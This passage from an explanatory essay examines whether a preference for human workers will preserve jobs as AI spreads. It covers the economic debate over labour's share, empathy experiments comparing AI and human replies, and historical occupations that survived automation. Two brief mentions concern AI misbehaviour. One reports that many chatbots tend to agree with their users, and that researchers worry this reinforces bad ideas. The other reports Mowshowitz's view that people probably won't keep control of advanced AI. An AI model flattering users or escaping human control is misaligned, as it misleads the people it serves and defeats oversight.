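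To put this into the formula, Trammell lets the ceiling on satisfaction from machine-made goods, N, rise as people invent new products:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

The table compares a world where invention has stopped with one where it keeps pace with the growth in machine-made goods. L is 1 throughout.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour's share if N stays at 10 | Labour's share if N grows as fast as K |
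|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

This argument requires invention to grow at nearly the same rate as production. If K grew a hundredfold from the first row while N grew only tenfold, labour's share would rise to 89 per cent. Trammell thinks invention will keep up for an extremely long time, because AI will do the inventing and the range of things it could invent is almost endless. That is a guess about research nobody has done yet. The history of Mongolia supports it only in part, since new products created plenty of work for people for most of the past thousand years.

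The formula also assumes that the value of human work never improves. If an hour with a teacher or doctor became more valuable as fast as machines multiplied, labour's share would stay at 9 per cent in every row. Trammell admits that some human activities may have no substitute at any price, though he doesn't think most human work is like that. He can imagine spending a quintillion dollars on new entertainment without producing anything people prefer to watching Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

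### Rich households and the American labour share

Imas and Trammell both rely on Hubmer (2018), *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, for evidence of what has happened so far. Hubmer traced how much of the price of 373 goods and services went to workers, including those who made the parts and materials, and matched these figures to the spending of about 92,000 American households. Workers received 6 to 8 cents more of each dollar spent by a household near the top of the income scale (the 90th percentile) than of each dollar spent by one near the bottom (the 10th percentile).

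This suggests that labour's share should rise as the country gets richer. Hubmer estimated that rising incomes did push it up, but that cheaper equipment pushed it down by more. As machines and software fell in price, companies replaced so many workers with them that capital made up a growing share of their costs.

| Effect on labour's share, in percentage points | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Total |
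|---|---|---|---|
| Richer households buying more labour-intensive things | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Companies replacing workers with capital | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
| Buyers switching to goods that had become cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Change in Hubmer's model | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
| Change in the data | +0.2 | −6.8 | −6.6 |

Until the early 1980s, rising incomes raised labour's share roughly as much as technology lowered it. After that, the price of equipment fell faster, and technology lowered the share by about 3.2 percentage points a decade while rising incomes raised it by only 1.4. The published version of the study, Hubmer (2023), also finds that labour's share was fairly stable until about 1980 and then declined.

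The decline seems to have continued since then. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share of business income going to workers fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026. But Imas told Patel that statisticians have changed their methods, and cited work by an economist named Atkinson in which the share hasn't fallen at all if the accounting stays the same.

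Hubmer's results support Trammell's view more than Imas's. They show that a real shift in spending towards labour-intensive things can coexist with a falling labour share, which Trammell expects to continue. Imas accepts this and says the share can shrink and still be substantial. But the results are limited evidence about a preference for people. Hubmer measured how much labour went into each product, and much of that labour came from people customers never met, such as lorry drivers and factory workers. Companies hired them because they needed the work done. If AI can do those jobs, the extra labour in what rich households buy could disappear even if their tastes don't change.

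### What Imas and Trammell still disagree about

At the end of his essay, Imas replied that Trammell was asking what happens to labour's share in the very long run, while he was asking where spending and jobs go in rich countries as AI makes commodities cheap. Trammell answered in the comments that, if so, his question was the one that mattered for labour's share. He also pointed out that the formal model behind Imas's essay had no new products in it. Imas eventually agreed that he had overstated the difference. He said they both expect new products but disagree about whether these will outweigh the shift towards human services.

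Trammell and Imas disagree partly because they count different things as human work. Trammell looks mainly at performers, who have always received a tiny share of spending. Imas calls performers a red herring, and his main example is Starbucks, which automated its coffee-making for years, decided that this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, has credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and better seats with persuading customers to stay longer. Only the handwritten notes need a person, which weakens the example.

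Trammell's most important concession is that if things like medicine and coffee are partly relational, spending on human involvement may have risen a great deal and could keep rising. This spending is hard to measure, because when a patient pays $300 to see a doctor, nobody knows how much of it she is paying for the doctor to be human.

Imas and Trammell also disagree about billionaires' taste for handmade things, which Imas treats as a sign of what other people will want when they are richer. Trammell thinks this is like predicting how an American on $40,000 a year would spend money today by studying a rich person in medieval England. The medieval person spent a lot on human service partly because nobody had yet invented the things he would have bought instead. Imas replied that medieval people, unlike billionaires, had no automated alternatives to reject. That is true, but billionaires'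 choices show only that existing machine-made goods haven't satisfied them, and future ones might.

In the interview with Patel, Imas and Trammell argued about people who never stop accumulating wealth. Imas said such people usually want admiration, citing industrialists who built libraries. He also expects them to spend more once machines are so plentiful that investing in them earns little. Trammell replied that some people have always wanted to accumulate for its own sake. He said they never took over the economy because their heirs wasted the money or their foundations gave it away, and that this could change if rich people lived much longer. When Patel suggested that a few exceptions might be enough, Imas said, "I have nothing to say about that."

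Imas suggested that evolution might preserve the preference for people, since those who like human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. But liking human company doesn't necessarily mean wanting to pay for it, and Trammell thinks birth rates would matter little if the people with most of the wealth never died.

By the end of the interview, Imas and Trammell were closer than their essays suggest. Imas accepted that labour's share would go to zero if new machine-made products arrived fast enough and nothing similar happened in human services. Trammell said he expected this but that it "could go either way".

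### Pay when displaced workers move into human services

A falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling pay. Trammell takes no position on which way wages will go. He says they rise in the simplest models but could fall to zero, for instance if people no longer want to spend time on human services. In Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), wages end up equal to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of GDP goes to zero as computing power grows. That wage needn't be low. Patel noted that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from a few years ago, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, because better AI models have made computing power more useful. Someone whose customers want a human could charge more than the value of that computing power, by up to the human premium.

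Her earnings also depend on how many other people want the same job. Suppose a country has 100 workers, 30 of them in human services. AI takes over the other 70 jobs, 50 of those workers move into human services and 20 stop working. Average income doubles. If human services have an income elasticity of 1.2, the figure that Comin and colleagues found for American services in general, spending on them rises about 2.3 times. But 80 people now share that money instead of 30, so each earns 14 per cent less than before.

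Faster growth or a stronger preference would raise these workers' pay. With an elasticity of 1.5, each would earn 6 per cent more than before. If the elasticity stayed at 1.2 but average income quadrupled, their pay would almost double. In all these cases, their pay would still fall far behind average income.

Crowding lowers pay even in Trammell's first formula, the one that favours workers, because people can have enough singing lessons, just as they can have enough toasters. If the amount of human work doubles from 1 to 2, the value of one more unit falls from 0.37 to 0.14. Workers' combined pay then buys about a quarter less in machine-made goods than before, unless those goods have become cheaper in the meantime. They might be so cheap by then that a lower wage would buy far more of them, but it wouldn't necessarily buy more of what stays scarce, such as a flat in a popular city.

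Imas described a case like this to Patel. Telephone companies automated switchboard operators' work between about 1920 and 1940, although the technology existed earlier. The operators found other jobs, but these paid less and many offered too little work. Imas worries that AI could slowly do the same to many occupations. A sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would be a national emergency, and governments would probably respond quickly, as they did during the pandemic. But a gradual move into worse-paid jobs might never prompt them to act.

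### Stars and rich customers

Average pay can also hide large differences. Julia Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, expects an economy based on human presence to split into many small worlds, each with its own idea of excellence. AI would make this easier by cutting the cost of producing things for a tiny audience. But she expects each world to have its own stars, an idea that goes back to the economist Sherwin Rosen. The best reviewer of fountain pens has a far bigger audience than the tenth best. If 100 people work in a field whose customers spend $10 million a year, they earn an average of $100,000. If the top five take $8 million, the other 95 earn about $21,000 each.

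This problem is serious for work that one person can deliver to millions through a screen, but much less so for nursing, because even the best nurse can look after only a few patients at once. Performers therefore have more reason to worry about losing audiences to stars, and nurses about competition from displaced workers.

Willemyns adds that likability would become a valuable skill, and she thinks it is no less fair a basis for pay than intelligence, since both are about equally heritable. One of her readers objected that schools can teach knowledge work, but that a school that teaches charisma is harder to imagine. If that is right, becoming a popular host might be harder for a displaced accountant than becoming a clerk was for a displaced farm worker.

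A more basic worry, raised by several readers in the comments on Imas's essay, is that few people would be able to afford human services. One reader wrote that if displaced workers have little money and a small number of owners have most of it, most people would be competing to serve the rich, which the reader called "servitude".

Time limits how much work the rich could provide. Suppose for every owner there are 50 people who need a job attending to him. At 2,000 hours a year each, they would supply 100,000 hours. A year has only 8,760 hours, so to employ them all he would need about eleven with him at every moment, day and night. He could employ more people to make things for him, such as clothes and furniture, but eventually he would run out of room or interest.

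Workers also buy services from one another, which adds to their total earnings. Suppose the owners spend $100 on human services, and workers spend 20 cents of every dollar they earn on other workers' services. The $100 then leads to another $20, which leads to another $4, and so on, for a total of $125. If workers spent half their income on one another, the total would be $200. Patel made a related point to Imas, that people keep spending money on machine-made goods, and machines don't spend any of it on human services. The poorer workers are, the smaller the share of their income they are likely to spend on one another, because they need machine-made food and clothes first.

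*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper from February 2026, describes a "status games economy" in which people pay more for human work because it can't scale, and proof that a human was involved becomes a status symbol. The best-paid workers there would be those who give a customer their undivided attention. Many people could do this work, but it would pay well only if rich customers cared which of them did it.

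Trammell is more hopeful about who could afford to buy. He told Patel that if machines become that productive, even a little money invested beforehand would grow quickly and buy a lot. This would not help people without savings unless governments gave them a share of the wealth.

### How many jobs the preference could support

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier is optimistic about jobs for the next 10 to 20 years. He expects AI to improve unevenly and companies to adopt it slowly, so people working with AI will do better than AI alone for a long time. After that, he thinks people would still have work where customers want a human. He expects people to stop being needed only when several demanding conditions hold, including that nobody wants human work at all.

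The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but thinks the last condition is too strict, because most human jobs can disappear long before demand for human work reaches zero. He also expects unemployment to rise during the second half of Krier's period. Displaced workers usually move into new jobs, including ones that weren't worth paying anyone to do before. Mowshowitz thinks this will work for a while, until AI starts doing the new jobs as soon as they appear.

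That would leave only the jobs that consist of being human. Mowshowitz accepts that these will exist, but he doesn't see how they could come close to employing everyone, given who would have the money to buy such services and what AI would offer instead. He gives no figure, and he also doubts that wages would rise in such a world. He says all these forecasts rest on the assumption that people will stay in control of advanced AI and receive the benefits, and he thinks they probably won't.

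Kevin Kohler's *Why Swiss Watches and Taylor Swift Are AGI Proof* estimates how much work the demand for luxury goods could support. Kohler, who works on technology policy, starts with mechanical watches. A $10 quartz watch keeps time far better than the Patek Philippe that sold for $31 million, so buyers of expensive watches must want something other than accuracy. He classes these watches as Veblen goods, which people want more as the price rises, because the price shows that few others can have them. In 2023 the market for personal luxury goods was worth about $362 billion, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the world economy. If all of that went to workers on average incomes, it would support about three in every thousand workers worldwide.

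Kohler thinks this market can grow, but not by much, because a good that everybody buys is no longer exclusive. He concludes that such jobs are unlikely ever to provide an income for a large part of the population. In an earlier comment, he also doubted that everyone could move into them, but said that labour's share of income was "definitely not zero".

His figure is a reasonable estimate for luxury goods but a poor one for the preference as a whole. It leaves out nurses, teachers and therapists, whose customers want attention and don't mind if other people get it too. It also includes handbags and perfume made largely in factories, and the profits of the companies that sell them. Imas's figure of nearly 50 million American jobs is too high, because it includes people customers never meet.

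Kohler also gives the example of pineapples, which were so expensive in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe that hosts rented them to display at banquets. Growers then learned to produce them in bulk, and they became cheap enough to put on pizza. Nobody can mass-produce human attention in the same way, so it might hold its value better. But when pineapples became cheap, hosts found other ways to compete, and rich people who now show off their personal chefs could also move on to something else.

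## What people get from a human carer, therapist or teacher

Machines can't produce human attention, but this protects the jobs of nurses, therapists and teachers only if patients and students get something from it that a machine couldn't give them. For decades, sociologists have studied what that might be, starting with the worker's feelings.

In *The Managed Heart* (1983), Arlie Russell Hochschild described how airlines trained flight attendants to stay warm towards rude passengers. She called this emotional labour, meaning that workers manage their feelings because their employer sells the result. Some only display the feeling the job requires, while others try to make themselves feel it. Hochschild worried mostly about the workers, who could lose touch with their emotions. Her account gives little reason to think their jobs are safe, since a passenger who just wants a pleasant manner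 could get one from a machine.

### Being seen by another person

For *The Last Human Job*, Allison Pugh (2024) interviewed and observed doctors, teachers, coaches, chaplains, therapists, carers and hairdressers. She calls what their work has in common connective labour, which she defined in UVA Today's *Q&A* as "the work of seeing the other" and having that person feel seen. The worker takes in what someone is going through and reflects it back. La Vie des idées (2025) stresses that the worker feels valued in return. Karen Levy (2025), reviewing Pugh's book, finds this kind of recognition in jobs from physician to funeral director.

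Pugh opens with Erin Nash, an apprentice chaplain at a hospital on the American East Coast. Jacobin's *Capital Is Degrading Connective Labor* (2025) retells Nash's meeting with a patient who was terrified and furious about getting a breathing tube. A chaplain offers no treatment, so whatever a patient gains from such a visit has to come from the meeting itself.

Most connective labour also serves some other purpose. A pupil who thinks her teacher has noticed her may try harder, and a patient who trusts his doctor may admit that he has stopped taking his pills. Pugh told UVA Today that connective labour drives teaching, counselling and healing, but that people don't necessarily pay for it directly. If parents pay a tutor only so that their child learns to read, their preference for a human tutor is instrumental. The chaplain's patient is much closer to wanting human contact for its own sake.

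### Scripts and time limits

Pugh argues that employers were making this work mechanical before any machine could do it. Managers hand out scripts and checklists, limit the length of appointments and ask workers to record everything they do. She told the journalist Richard Eisenberg that some staff face penalties for staying past the end of a shift to brief the next person on a patient, so patients are "just being dumped". Software can also read kind phrases from a checklist, so a patient who has only known nurses who work that way loses little by switching to software.

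Suppose a care worker makes eight 15-minute visits and spends five minutes of each on paperwork. If software takes over the paperwork, her employer could keep the visits at 15 minutes and give each client five more minutes of her attention. Or it could cut them to ten minutes, so that eight visits take 80 minutes instead of 120 and the firm needs a third fewer workers. The client gets more of what Pugh describes only if whoever pays for the visits insists on it.

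Pugh also answers the common argument that a machine is better than nothing for people who have nobody. She replies that the shortage of carers is a choice, because societies could train and pay more of them. If they settle for machines, she expects rich people to get human attention and everyone else to get software. This is a good objection to a policy of automating care, but a lonely person with nobody to talk to now might still be better off with a chatbot. In that case the chatbot replaces no worker, though it may make it easier for a government to put off hiring one.

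The other argument is that machines are better than people because they never get tired and don't judge. Pugh told Eisenberg that there is "something uniquely powerful about a human being seeing you". She accepts that being seen carries a risk of shame, but she thinks acceptance means more when it comes from a person who could have judged and didn't.

### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

In Susskind's version of this idea, machines can understand an emotion but can't share it. Psychologists usually add a third element, the wish to help. When a woman's mother dies, a friend might recognise that she is numb rather than calm, feel sad himself, and want to do something for her. Researchers call these cognitive, affective and motivational empathy.

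Clients may not want a professional to share their feelings as well as understand them and want to help. A hospice nurse who fully felt every patient's grief would probably not last a year in the job, and few patients would want her to feel it. They may care more that she understands them and wants to help. A machine can plausibly understand patients, but whether it can want to help them depends on whether behaving helpfully counts as wanting to help.

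### The same reply with a different label

Researchers have tried to find out what people want by showing them a comforting message and varying who they think wrote it. As in the experiment with computer games, the aim is to separate the quality of the work from the effect of knowing who did it.

In an early study, *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat, with a label that was sometimes false. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, partly because they concentrated on emotional support, while human writers tended to offer practical suggestions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so people with correctly labelled replies felt equally heard whether a person or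 AI had written them, as Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, nine studies with 6,282 participants. In a typical study, people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply. An AI had written all the replies, but half the participants believed that another participant had written theirs, and half believed that an AI had. In the first study, with 725 people, those who believed a person had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic, so the average person in that group gave a higher rating than about 63 per cent of the other group.

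The result seems to hold up with newer AI models. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the study with 272 people and a different AI model and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47. Both groups rated the replies highly, but people who thought a machine had written them liked them less.

Rubin and colleagues then asked the AI to write replies that each emphasised one kind of empathy. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that when a reply showed understanding, people rated it almost the same whoever they thought had written it. They rated replies expressing shared feeling or concern higher if they thought a person had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern. These results support Susskind's distinction, although they suggest that the wish to help matters as well as shared feeling. They also suggest that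 clients who mainly want someone to understand their problem have less reason to insist on a person.

A human author who uses AI may lose the advantage of seeming more empathic. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 1,050 people medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. People who believed a human had written the advice rated it 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than people who believed an AI had. Advice labelled as a human working with an AI was rated no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone. Employers still have a good reason to give their staff AI help, because in a randomised trial described in *Human 2.0?*, suggestions from an AI led people to write more empathic messages to those seeking support.

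If clients start to suspect that software wrote every comforting message they receive, they could stop placing extra value on written comfort, even if they still prefer people. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* raises this concern about sincerity. It should affect online counsellors much more than nurses, since patients can see the nurse at their bedside.

### Does the label still matter in 2026?

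In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) mostly found that, contrary to their expectations, readers didn't mark AI advice down. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. The figures below are average ratings out of five.

| What readers rated | Actual author | Readers believed a person wrote it | Readers believed an AI wrote it |
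|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Person | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Overall quality | AI | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Seems to share the friend's feelings | Person | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| Seems to share the friend's feelings | AI | 3.34 | 3.23 |

Outside a laboratory, labels are usually true, so the useful comparison is between a person's advice labelled as human and an AI's advice labelled as AI. The AI's advice scored higher on quality (3.91 to 3.64), and the person's scored higher on sharing feelings (3.46 to 3.23). The label's effects in this experiment were too small to rule out chance.

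However, nearly a third of the original participants had forgotten the label, and the researchers had to exclude them. In a second experiment with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page. Believing that an AI had written the advice lowered the quality rating by 0.31 points, while advice that really came from the AI scored 0.59 points higher. The text therefore mattered almost twice as much as the label. The AI label also lowered the rating for shared feeling by 0.33 points, but the actual author made no clear difference to that rating.

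Festor and colleagues suggest that people may be getting used to AI. But their participants were judging advice to somebody else about an imaginary break-up, and the researchers had picked the AI texts that sounded most human. People in real distress may care more about whether a human is answering.

### Who the machine is competing with

Many of these comparisons use weak human answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* summarises a well-known study of 195 medical questions from an online forum. Clinicians who didn't know the source rated 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors' answers. The doctors were replying to strangers, and their answers were much shorter. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a review that pooled 13 such studies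 and found that AI scored higher on empathy. Most of the studies used written text, and many relied on outside raters instead of patients.

AI replies have also scored higher than those of people with relevant training. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), participants read replies to an account of verbal harassment and felt more heard by an AI than by human experts, by 0.82 standard deviations. The AI replies also left them feeling better able to cope, a measure on which the experts did no better than non-experts. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that outside raters judged AI replies to be more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders.

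The psychologist Mark Thornton has an explanation that doesn't require the machine to feel anything. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he compares AI's replies to the average of a crowd's guesses at a cow's weight, which is usually more accurate than any one guess. A model trained on millions of people's attempts to comfort one another can leave out the clumsy parts in a way that a tired counsellor can't.

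### Choosing a person, and waiting for one

Ratings don't show whom people would turn to if they could choose. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between human and AI empathy and were always told the truth about its source. In three of the four studies, they imagined a series of events, such as a father's death, and for each one picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI". In the fourth, they described six experiences of their own and later received real replies to some of these. They rated the replies on a seven-point scale.

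| Who wrote the human replies | Participants | How often people chose the human | AI's lead in how heard people felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student assistants | 152 | 57% | 0.89* |
| Student assistants | 196 | 58% | 0.84 |
| Crisis responders, and writers selected for their empathy | 195 | 62% | 0.21 |
| Strangers, answering the participant's own experiences | 148 | 58% | 0.26 |

*In this study, the rating combined feeling heard with other judgements of the reply.

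People chose the human more often than not, then rated the AI higher. Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox, but people may want something from a human that the ratings don't measure. The researchers note that the AI's replies did not reliably seem more authentic than good human replies or make people feel more connected to the writer.

The preference was fairly weak, though, since choosing at random would produce 50 per cent rather than 57. In two of the four studies, about a quarter of participants picked the AI most of the time. The human was also free in these studies, and replied immediately in the first three. Even a small fee for the human would presumably have lowered the 57 per cent, perhaps to below half.

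Better human replies cut the AI's lead by about three-quarters, and people chose the human slightly more often. This fits Pugh's argument about rushed work. A service that hires good people and gives them time has a better chance of keeping its clients than one that hires whoever is available.

Rubin and colleagues tested the preference using delay instead of money, offering people an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a person. According to Nautilus, 40 per cent were willing to wait up to two years for the person, and the other 60 per cent wanted the chatbot's immediate reply. Those willing to wait expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings and care about them. The others mostly wanted speed or were curious about the AI.

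In an earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, some people were willing to wait just as long for a person to read what they had written without replying. A message that arrives in two years can't comfort someone now, so either these people didn't need much help, which is likely in an online study, or they wanted somebody to know what they had written about. The second wish is real, but meeting it wouldn't create much work, since one full-time reader could get through 60,000 messages a year if each took two minutes.

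Researchers disagree about how much AI's lack of feeling matters. Michael Inzlicht has written in praise of empathic AI, and Anat Perry has argued that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. But they co-wrote *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review which concludes that people rate AI's words higher than a human's, rate them lower when they learn that AI wrote them, and still tend to prefer a human.

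### When it helps that nobody is judging

People sometimes prefer a machine because it isn't a person. Jabarian and Henkel's job applicants may have felt less embarrassed in front of an AI interviewer, and the same can be true of people who need comfort. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 working Americans. In the first, 600 people imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them, wrote about it, and then heard the same recorded message of support. Half thought it came from a co-worker and half from an AI.

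People who believed they were dealing with an AI worried less about being judged than those who believed they were dealing with a human (3.00 out of 5 compared with 3.45). They also felt less anxious (3.19 compared with 3.73). In a second study of 1,099 people, it made no difference whether the supposed human was a co-worker or a stranger on a helpline, and the AI did better than both.

The advantage was smaller when participants talked to real people and real chatbots. In a study of 448 people who exchanged one message each way, those who wrote to the AI were again less afraid of being judged, but weren't clearly less stressed or anxious. In another, 401 people had a full conversation with either a chatbot or a person, and on average the two groups found their conversations about equally effective.

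Raveendhran and Foulk also found a label effect, but opposite to Rubin's. In one study, 294 people talked to the same chatbot, and those who knew it was an AI found it more helpful than those who thought they were talking to a trained helpline worker. Expectations probably explain much of the difference. People expected little empathy from an AI and were pleasantly surprised, but the same reply may disappoint them if they think it comes from a trained professional. The topic matters too, since people may care more about not looking foolish than about empathy after a quarrel with a neighbour, but not after a bereavement.

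The advantage of empathic chatbots may not last. As people get used to them, they will expect more and be less impressed. They might also become more wary if a chatbot remembers everything they say and they don't know who else can read it.

### Therapy, tutoring and companionship in use

Many people already turn to AI for support. The Association for Psychological Science cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13 per cent of adolescents had used it for emotional support or mental health advice. Festor and colleagues cite surveys in which a third of people in Britain had used it for emotional support and 52 per cent of American teenagers regularly used it as a conversation partner. The figures for teenagers differ so much partly because chatting to an AI is different from asking it for help.

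These numbers don't show how many therapists or counsellors have lost work, because someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day might otherwise have told a friend, or nobody. Users' reactions also vary. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for managing stress, one participant said that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Another could tell it was a bot but felt it was trying to be understanding.

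In the best-known trial of AI therapy, published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average. Participants rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist, which weakens the idea that such a bond needs a person. But the trial compared the chatbot with no treatment, so it supports the "better than nothing" argument without showing whether a human therapist would have helped more. The researchers also monitored the conversations, so participants still had human oversight.

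AI tutoring has produced both good and bad results. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students at Harvard one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students access to AI while they practised maths. In a later exam without AI, those who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than students who had practised without one, apparently because they had let it do the work. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this drop in scores.

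Neither trial tested what Pugh thinks teachers provide. Harvard physics students mostly want to learn physics, but a 13-year-old who has decided that she is bad at maths may need someone whose opinion she cares about to expect better of her. Whether an AI could do this is an open question, and the answer would determine how many staff a school could cut without its pupils learning less.

### Over months and years

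Nearly all the experiments lasted only minutes. Over longer periods, familiarity might make people either more or less willing to rely on a machine. Wenger and colleagues cite evidence that good experiences with AI reduce people's aversion to it. But Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas, told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds a relationship they can draw on later, whereas a chatbot's empathy goes only one way.

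Ong's point applies more to friends than to professionals. A client can't ask her therapist for a lift to the airport, and their relationship is also one-sided. After years with the same therapist, she mostly gains someone who knows her history and will tell her when she is wrong. A chatbot with a good memory might know her history too, but disagreement is harder to get from one at present because many chatbots tend to agree with their users. Ong and Thornton both worry that constant agreement could reinforce bad ideas or pull people away from others. Developers could build a chatbot that disagrees more, but it might lose some users who came to it to avoid criticism.

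The evidence on AI companions, which people use as friends or romantic partners, is mixed. Raveendhran and Foulk cite research in which companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In Zhao's earlier work on Character.AI, a popular companion service, people who used companions more had lower well-being. Zhao points out that this is only a correlation, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion.

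### When the person is rushed, expensive or absent

A preference for a human therapist makes little difference to someone who can't get an appointment. Ong notes that he can text an AI at two in the morning and it will answer for as long as he likes. Few human services are available like that, and the people who most need company at that hour often have the fewest alternatives.

Cost may matter even more. Suppose 1,000 people in a town want support every week, and 600 of them would choose a human therapist if it cost the same as a chatbot. A session costs $120, and only 150 of those 600 are able and willing to pay. If a therapist sees 25 clients a week, the town has work for six therapists. If an insurer or the government pays instead, all 600 can have a therapist and there is work for 24, even though the townspeople's preferences are the same.

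Patients get comfort from being seen by another person, but their insurer pays for results it can measure, such as lower scores on a depression questionnaire. If a chatbot produces the same scores for a few dollars, the insurer has little reason to fund a therapist. Patients who want a human therapist would then have to pay for one themselves or persuade the insurer that the questionnaire doesn't measure something they value.

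## Jobs that machines could have taken long ago

The experiments with comforting messages and AI tutors lasted minutes or weeks, so they can't show whether a preference for people holds up over decades. Older machines have been around long enough to test this. In his essay for EIG, Ozimek argues that many jobs have survived long after machines could do them because customers like the human touch. He counts more than 200,000 musicians and composers in the United States today, along with 1.9 million waiters, 3.2 million cashiers and 67,500 travel agents.

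The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports the economist James Bessen's finding that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, the lift operator. But an occupation that has lost nine-tenths of its workers still counts as surviving. The table therefore compares the number of workers per head of population, since an equally common preference for dealing with people should employ more people in a bigger country. The earlier year is at or near each occupation's peak by this measure.

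| Occupation (United States) | Machine | Earlier number (per 100,000 people) | Later number (per 100,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | Self-checkout, common by the 2000s | 3.6 million in 2018 (1,100) | 3.2 million in the mid-2020s (940) |
| Waiters | Table tablets, 2013 | 2.6 million in 2018 (795) | 2.3 million in 2025 (668) |
| Bank tellers | Cash machines, 1969 | 600,000 in 2008 (197) | 350,000 in 2023 (104) |
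| Travel agents | Online booking, 1996 | 124,000 in 2000 (44) | 67,500 in the mid-2020s (20) |
| Musicians | Player piano, 1895; sound film, 1927 | 139,000 in 1910 (151) | 200,000 in the mid-2020s (59) |
| Lift operators | Fully automatic lifts, 1950 | 97,000 in 1950 (64) | 37,000 in 1970 (18) |
| Tailors | Factory-made clothes | 205,000 in 1910 (222) | 71,000 in 1970 (35) |
| Dressmakers outside factories | Factory-made clothes | 467,000 in 1910 (507) | 102,000 in 1970 (50) |

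The figures up to 1970 come from the U.S. Census Bureau's historical tables, which count people. Most later figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts jobs, so a waiter who works in two restaurants appears twice. That is why the table shows more waiters than Ozimek reports.

### Musicians

Edwin Votey's player piano read music from a roll of paper and needed a person only to pump the pedals. Hotels and bars still hire pianists 130 years after its invention, and hardly anyone uses a player piano. Ozimek adds that there are more musicians now than at any time since 1850.

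One of his readers objected that the population has grown to about four and a half times its 1900 size and the number of musicians to only about two and a half times, so there are roughly half as many musicians per person. Official figures support this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Report on Occupations* counted 92,174 musicians in 1900, or 121 for every 100,000 people, compared with about 59 now.

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 1900 figure includes music teachers, while Ozimek describes his as musicians and composers. If a third of those counted in 1900 mainly taught, there were about 81 performers per 100,000 people, and that rate has since fallen by about a quarter. Even so, Americans have become many times richer, and a luxury should have grown faster than the population. If musicians' pay had only kept up with everyone else's, their share of national income would have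 fallen along with their share of the population.

Growth in the census count of musicians and music teachers stopped around 1930. The count was 165,000 in 1930, 167,000 in 1940 and 166,000 in 1950, while the population grew by 23 per cent. In those decades, radio and sound film replaced the bands that had played in cinemas. The count included musicians who were looking for work, so the number with jobs may have fallen.

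Pay is harder to judge. The median was $42.45 an hour in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers*, but part-time work is common. An older Bureau survey found only 35,520 musicians and singers on an employer's payroll, so most of Ozimek's 200,000 presumably work for themselves. The Bureau expects employment to grow by 1 per cent over ten years.

Live music is still among the best evidence that a preference for people limits what machines can replace, because people pay to hear a mediocre band in a bar even though a recording of a great one costs almost nothing. In *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), an Economic Innovation Group podcast, Ozimek suggests that listeners like not knowing what will come next. But the preference applies only on certain occasions, and most of the time people hear music, at home or in the car, they are content with a machine. Recordings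 also replaced only the musician's presence. A person still wrote and played the music, so recordings aren't evidence of whether listeners will accept music that no human made.

### Lift operators

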